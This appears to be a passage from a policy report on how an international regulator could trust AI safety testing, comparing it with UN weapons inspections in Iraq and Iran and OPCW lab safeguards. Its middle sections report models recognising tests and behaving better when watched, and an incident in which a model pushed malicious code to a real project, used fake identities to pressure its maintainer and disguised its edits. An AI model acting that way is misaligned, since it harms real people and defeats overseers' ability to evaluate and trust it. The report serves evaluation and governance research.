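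The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred slightly different wordings of one request may all test the same weakness and reveal little about how the model responds to requests in another language or spread over a long conversation. The trials also have to resemble the way people will use the model, including people trying hard to get round its safeguards.

Above all, the model must behave in use as it does in tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but fails 5% of the time when it does not think it is being tested. The average failure rate in testing would then be only 0.5%, and testers would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. If they saw none, they would report a rate below about 1%, but the rate would be 5% in any use that the model did not mistake for a test. If the model recognised every test, no number of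 trials would reveal the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Several developers and testers reported in 2026 that models recognise tests. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5 said that the model showed significant awareness of being evaluated and often reasoned about being graded. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, reported more signs of such awareness than in the company's earlier models.

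A model may even work out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI put the open-source AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred an operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Good behaviour in a test is much harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. The suspicion does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, and a model may suspect a test and misbehave anyway. A regulator would need to know how often the model's output expressed such suspicions, as well as how often the model passed, and even that would miss any suspicions that did not appear in the output.

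### The test of July 2026

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. One model that AISI was testing acted against real people, apparently reasoning that they were part of the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the models not to use the internet for other purposes or not to deceive people.

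In 10 of the 122 runs, models went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

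AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had begun. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had given the models a connection to the outside world, so they had not broken out of their sandbox.

Some runs also contained a mistake that made the task appear unsolvable to the model unless it went beyond its limits. This may have encouraged the behaviour but does not fully explain it, since Mythos 5 did the same in some runs with the right instructions.

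Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Even if the runs had been independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably lie anywhere between 11% and 35%. A regulator could rely on the finding that the model was capable of such conduct, but not on the percentage.

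Both AISI and Anthropic then replayed the incident in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express reported that attacks did not become less frequent when the researchers repeatedly told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

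Anthropic replayed the original run from a particular point. Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This is a large difference in behaviour after that point, but it does not show how often the models would reach it.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realised they were being evaluated. A regulator deciding whether a new version was safe enough would face the same disagreement, and would need more realistic tests or evidence from actual use to settle it.

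Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because the model could behave just as badly outside a test if it wrongly decided that its victims were imaginary. The advice would also stop a company from dismissing every bad result on the grounds that the model thought the scenario was not real.

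### Testing dangerous models safely

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made the changes it considered necessary and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and new monitoring can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. AISI also reconsidered the design of its tests and test environments. In a later post, AISI (2026) set out the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

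An international regulator should require these precautions of any laboratory it designates. It would also have to decide who pays when a test in one country damages a computer in another, which is still unsettled under voluntary testing.

Making a test safer may also make it less realistic. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a scenario simulated entirely by other AI models, including the results of its actions, so that it could not affect a real system. This was much safer than giving it internet access. But a model may detect flaws in a simulation and treat its actions there as having no real consequences, which makes the test results harder to apply to the real world.

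Laboratories also need good records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* cites a series of mishaps in 2026, including one in which a company told a model that it had no internet access when it did. The article raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers such an error months later could identify the past tests affected. Anthropic was able to review more than 141,000 of its hacking tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. A regulator that had approved a model based on a faulty test would need to trace the error in the same way and reopen its decision.

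### Is it too early for binding rules?

The science is arguably too immature for binding rules. AISI's hardest hacking test remained useful for far less time than the institute had expected, and its newest contained a mistake that helped the models. Tests of how models will behave are even less mature. A law that named a particular test and pass mark would soon be out of date, and might reward developers whose models had merely learned to recognise the test.

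There is also evidence that some dangers appear only after testing ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only during monitored use by its own staff. The article concludes that tests before release remain necessary but should not be the main form of control. Developers should also release models in stages, monitor them in use, deal with incidents and renew their authorisation at intervals.

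Blair and Hague concluded instead that because the science is immature, research and regulation should go together. The router in Zero Energy is a good example of why. A regulator that received only the score would not know that the models had begun with an advantage. One that worked closely with the laboratory could ask whether the models would have succeeded without that advantage, and have the test repeated before making a decision. Its staff would need to be able to read and understand the test records.

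The case for waiting is convincing against any rule that treats a passed test as proof of safety, but much weaker against other rules. A regulator can require companies to submit models for testing, report incidents and repair proven weaknesses without a mature science of evaluation. It can also require stronger protection for a model that has demonstrated a dangerous ability, preferably after a second laboratory has confirmed the result. The regulator can make these decisions without knowing everything a model might do, because they depend on what the model has done.

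Today's tests will rarely be enough for a regulator to prove that a model would cause a catastrophe, or for a developer to show that its model is safe. If the developer has the burden of proof, the regulator could end up blocking everything. A workable rule might set a specific trigger, such as the ability to take over a well-defended network unaided, and require the developer of a model that meets it to add agreed safeguards before release. The developer could challenge the result by asking for another test, but would have to delay the release until that test was done.

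Such a rule would sometimes delay a harmless model, but a delay of a few weeks is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model's weights. If a regulator instead waited two years for better science, anyone could by then have downloaded the kind of model it was trying to assess. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier at hacking, so the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

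## Whether states would trust another country's scientists

A company that doubts a test result can ask another laboratory to repeat the test, but a government may reject even the repeated result if it thinks the laboratories work for a rival. Weapons inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Better science can help in those of their disputes where the experts did not know enough, but not in those where the experts knew and governments failed to act.

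### Spies in the inspection teams

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical weapons, biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM owned very little. Ewen Buchanan, a British member of its staff, said in a Yale-UN Oral History (2001) interview that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid only support staff such as secretaries and travel clerks. Governments also provided equipment, including American laboratory instruments, British computers and German helicopters.

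The United States used this dependence to spy on Iraq's army, as Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post*. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons sites, and for three years its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that American technicians built and maintained. The technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relays to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the spying, according to Gellman's sources, and the messages were of no use to inspectors looking for banned weapons.

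Gellman relied on anonymous officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House said everything the United States did had supported UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew. The Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate eavesdropping operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about and used to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons.

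The spying damaged trust in UNSCOM, but it did not make its findings about weapons wrong. In March 1999 a panel told the UN Security Council that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone, although important gaps remained. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying while hiding weapons from them, and both sides' accusations turned out to be largely true. By the time the panel reported, Iraq had shut the inspectors out, following American and British air strikes in December 1998.

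The panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever it could and limit its use of staff lent free by governments. It also said the inspectors should buy equipment independently and do more scientific analysis in-house. Governments could give them intelligence, but the relationship should be "one-way only". UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, put its staff on the UN payroll, partly to keep out national intelligence agents, according to the Arms Control Association. Its team of 270 came from 44 countries, about three times as many as before, and only 27 were American, the Mail & Guardian reported. Staff on a UN salary can still report home in secret, but their formal employer is not a government with an interest in the result.

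An AI regulator that borrowed most of its scientists from CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute would repeat UNSCOM's mistake of relying on staff lent by governments. The IAEA also borrows experts, but they work among a much larger permanent staff.

Testing software needs as much scrutiny as the people who bring it. A program that runs inside a company's data centre could copy details of the model or leave a way in for hackers. The company and a laboratory from a rival country should be able to read the code before it runs. The British institute's testing platform, Inspect, is open source, as Rost notes, so a Chinese company could already read its code.

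### The forged documents from Niger

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, when the United States was preparing for war. Several governments gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq agreeing to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. The agency questioned both countries, and both denied the deal. It then obtained genuine letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the alleged contract documents.

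On 7 March 2003 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", and that outside experts agreed. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* reports that, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Some had feared that the aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but the agency concluded that they were probably for rockets.

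Within days, American intelligence officials wrote in a secret CIA memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (11 March 2003), that they did not dispute the finding about the documents. The United States had given the documents to the IAEA the month before and warned that it had doubts about them. The invasion of Iraq still began on 20 March, and later searches found no revived nuclear programme.

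The IAEA was therefore right about the science, on a question that mattered greatly to its most powerful member, but it could not prevent the war. It could contradict that member because it had genuine letters for comparison and its own nuclear experts.

The adviser might receive a leaked test record that appears to show a rival country's model designing a pathogen. To judge whether the record was genuine, its scientists would need the model, or at least the original logs and someone able to rerun the test. If they had only a summary from the accusing government, they could do little to verify the accusation.

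### Iran's accusations

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the main reason was that Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had been investigating since 2018. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces later joined the attacks.

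In the days before the war, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, repeatedly said he could not be sure Iran's programme was entirely peaceful, The National reported. After the war began, he told CNN that inspectors had found no sign of a systematic effort to make nuclear weapons. The statements are compatible, since inspectors can fail to find a weapons programme without being able to rule one out, but governments that want to act will quote whichever one suits them. Grossi also told CNN that military action was a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports, according to Okaz.

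Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said in response to the interview that Grossi had spoken too late. He accused him of making the agency a partner in an "unjust war of aggression", The Jerusalem Post reported. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Any inspection now needs the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to ARY News' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025).

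Iran complains mostly about how its enemies used the finding, and its complaints are not evidence that anyone measured the uranium traces incorrectly. The attack came the day after the vote, which makes the complaints somewhat more credible but does not prove that the vote caused the attack.

Since the attacks, however, nobody outside Iran has been able to check where its uranium enriched to 60% is. Before June 2025 the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of it, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that some had gone missing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

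Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, again refused access to the bombed sites until the war was over for good. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suggested the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Even an honest inspection could raise this worry, because the report on the damage would go to a Board on which the United States sits.

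AI tests would create similar worries. A report that a Chinese model can break into power networks might give Washington grounds for sanctions, and a detailed account of the model's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to attack it. A regulator could reduce the risk of attack by giving the full details only to the developer and the laboratories that had to check the result. Other governments would see the conclusion, how confident the testers were and what they could not rule out.

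### When governments do not act

On 9 September 2026, after putting off the decision three times, the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran's breach to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that Russia and China also joined Iran in disputing whether the agency had any legal basis for reporting on Iran. Russia and China can each veto sanctions, so the referral may achieve very little.

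*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), published by Lawfare, looks for lessons in earlier cases, including Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors did not know about Iran's secret nuclear work until Iranian whistleblowers revealed it in the early 2000s. Inspections then confirmed it, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in a 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Inspectors could not have prevented this, because the dispute was about whether the terms were good enough.

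Wasil's other two cases come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty banning those weapons. After investigators found that Syria had used them, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed tougher measures in the Security Council, which prevented governments from doing much about the findings.

The third case concerns Russia itself. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. Wasil points out that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into Russia's conduct. Ukraine did ask for technical help, and OPCW laboratories later confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans in war. But the OPCW was not asked to say who had used it, so there was no international finding about responsibility.

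Wasil concludes that verification is valuable but cannot replace the support of major powers, and that compliance will vary with politics. An AI agreement might still be worthwhile if it lasted long enough for scientists to learn how to control advanced systems.

The IAEA arguably succeeded at its technical task in Iraq in 2003 and, for as long as it had access, in Iran after 2003. Rost similarly rates the agency strong on accountability, because it can measure physical things, but weaker on its power to correct what it finds. A national AI safety body could not yet claim a comparable technical record. A government that wanted to dismiss its findings could point to real weaknesses in the tests, such as models that can detect when they are being tested.

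### How chemists guard against bias

The OPCW has to persuade hostile governments to accept results from one another's laboratories, some of which belong to defence ministries. It sends samples for outside analysis to at least two designated laboratories, which work separately. Like the IAEA, it hides where a sample came from. It also includes control samples that look the same as the real ones. Some contain a chemical added by OPCW staff, and others contain nothing of interest. If a laboratory misses the chemical or reports one that is not there, its other results may be wrong too.

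Laboratories earn their designation through proficiency tests. The OPCW sends every candidate the same samples, and each has about two weeks to identify the relevant chemicals and show its evidence. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that is absent. Designated laboratories must keep taking the tests and can lose their designation if they do badly. Chemists also publish the recommended methods, so a government that disputes a result can have its own experts check how the laboratory reached it.

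These precautions did not prevent a dispute over the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. British defence scientists identified a nerve agent, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the result. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, BZ. The OPCW explained that its staff had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Russia did not accept the British account, but other governments had a specific explanation to assess.

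### Which safeguards would work for AI

Hiding a model's origin is harder than hiding a sample's. Testers could reach the model through a neutral connection with its name removed, but its style, knowledge and recurring phrases might still reveal which model it is, especially as there are very few frontier models. Blind marking is more practical. After a test, the regulator could remove identifying details from the records and send them to scientists who had not run it. Without knowing which country the model came from, they would judge whether it had succeeded.

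Control samples could work well, because a regulator can make its own. It could train an open-weight model to help with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, then see which laboratories found this ability. Suppose a laboratory falsely reported 30% of dangerous models as safe and could not tell controls from real cases. Ten controls with a hidden ability would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of exposing at least one false report. But a laboratory that wanted to protect only its own country's models, and could recognise them, would report every other control correctly, so some controls would have to be altered versions of that country's models.

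The regulator could use the same method for proficiency tests, giving every candidate laboratory the same altered model, computing budget and deadline. It would have to hold these tests often, since a laboratory that could examine last year's models might not be able to examine this year's.

Two laboratories can easily test the same model separately when its weights are open. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, and the British and American institutes have assessed several. The best American models are mostly closed, so a second laboratory needs permission from the company and, in practice, from the American government. Access is restricted partly to protect trade secrets, since deep access to a model could help a competitor copy it. As a result, Western laboratories can check many of China's claims, while Chinese laboratories can check few of America's.

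The small number of capable laboratories makes this worse. If a rule barred the developer's country and its close allies from testing a model, an American model might go to a Chinese laboratory, which the United States would refuse, or to a small institute elsewhere that lacked the staff. A more realistic rule would pair a laboratory from the developer's country with one from outside its alliances. Singapore, for example, has an institute that already works on testing methods, but it would need many more people to test models regularly.

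A laboratory can publish its procedures, scoring rules and old questions, but it has to keep current questions private. Before the test, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. It would release the questions once they were no longer in use, and rivals could check them against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had swapped them to get a particular result.

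National security prevents countries from checking some of each other's work. Britain and the United States will not show China their classified tests of whether AI models can help someone build nuclear or biological weapons, and China would not show them its own. Those tests could still inform each government's decisions. But a regulator that needed the consent of all three should be cautious about basing an order on them, unless a test that every side could inspect supported the same conclusion.

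### Washington, Shanghai and Paris

Events in 2026 have made it harder for an American body to look independent. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". The order also created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Tabassi and colleagues note that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's cyber security agency in charge. NIST, which houses CAISI, got only a consultative role, and it was unclear whether the new arrangement would use CAISI's tests.

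On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Görgen blames the June order for the withdrawal, but that order was voluntary and the department acted under a separate power. Other governments lost access to the models whichever power was used.

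The NSA's role would worry anyone who remembered UNSCOM. Even Britain learned little about that operation. According to Gellman, British intelligence intercepted an Iranian message about suspicious transmissions from the UN's offices in Baghdad. It asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997 and did not get one. A British institute advising a global regulator would be in a weak position if the United States withheld information about an American model.

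China has been building its own institution. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Görgen describes its approach as multilateral, with a focus on poorer countries. This could give developing countries more of a voice than an American-led forum like the one Sam Altman proposed. But a laboratory that answered to the organisation's host government would face the same doubts that CAISI faced when it tested a Chinese model.

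The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted, followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American companies that signed have promised outside testing, but their government has not joined the agreement and has already shown that it can stop foreign testers.

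### Could one body advise all three?

CAISI would be the hardest of the three for other states to accept as sole adviser, because its mandate includes promoting American dominance in AI standards. A Chinese state laboratory would have an equally obvious conflict of interest, and other countries would struggle to check whether officials had influenced its findings.

The British institute has a better claim to other states' trust. It publishes many of its results, including unflattering ones about American models, and Britain has fewer frontier companies to protect. But it depends on American companies for access, and it worked with CAISI on the assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so China could reasonably see it as part of an American alliance. It also has no statutory basis, and Rost adds that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses it access. A law protecting its independence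 would strengthen its position in Britain, but would probably do less to persuade the Chinese government to trust it.

All three might accept a British laboratory as one of several, if an international staff chose the laboratories and wrote the findings. American, Russian and Chinese laboratories already analyse samples for the IAEA on those terms, even though their governments disagree about Iran. Grossi has also mediated between Russia and Ukraine to secure a ceasefire for repairs at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russia has occupied since 2022. Both countries had a strong interest in avoiding an accident there.

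The evidence for AI is thinner. Chinese and Western scientists have issued a joint statement calling for cooperation like that during the Cold War, and American and Chinese experts both sit on the UN's scientific panel. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing models. But the American, British and Chinese governments have not yet announced any test in which all three examine the same model.

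Scientists from different countries could start by testing one Chinese and one American open-weight model for something that requires no classified knowledge, such as whether the safeguards work equally well in English and Chinese. Each laboratory would submit its results to a neutral body before seeing the others'. If the results differed, the scientists could exchange records to find out why, without risking any company's secrets or delaying a model's release. They would still lack access to closed models, but governments would learn whether their scientists could agree on test results before asking them to settle a dispute.
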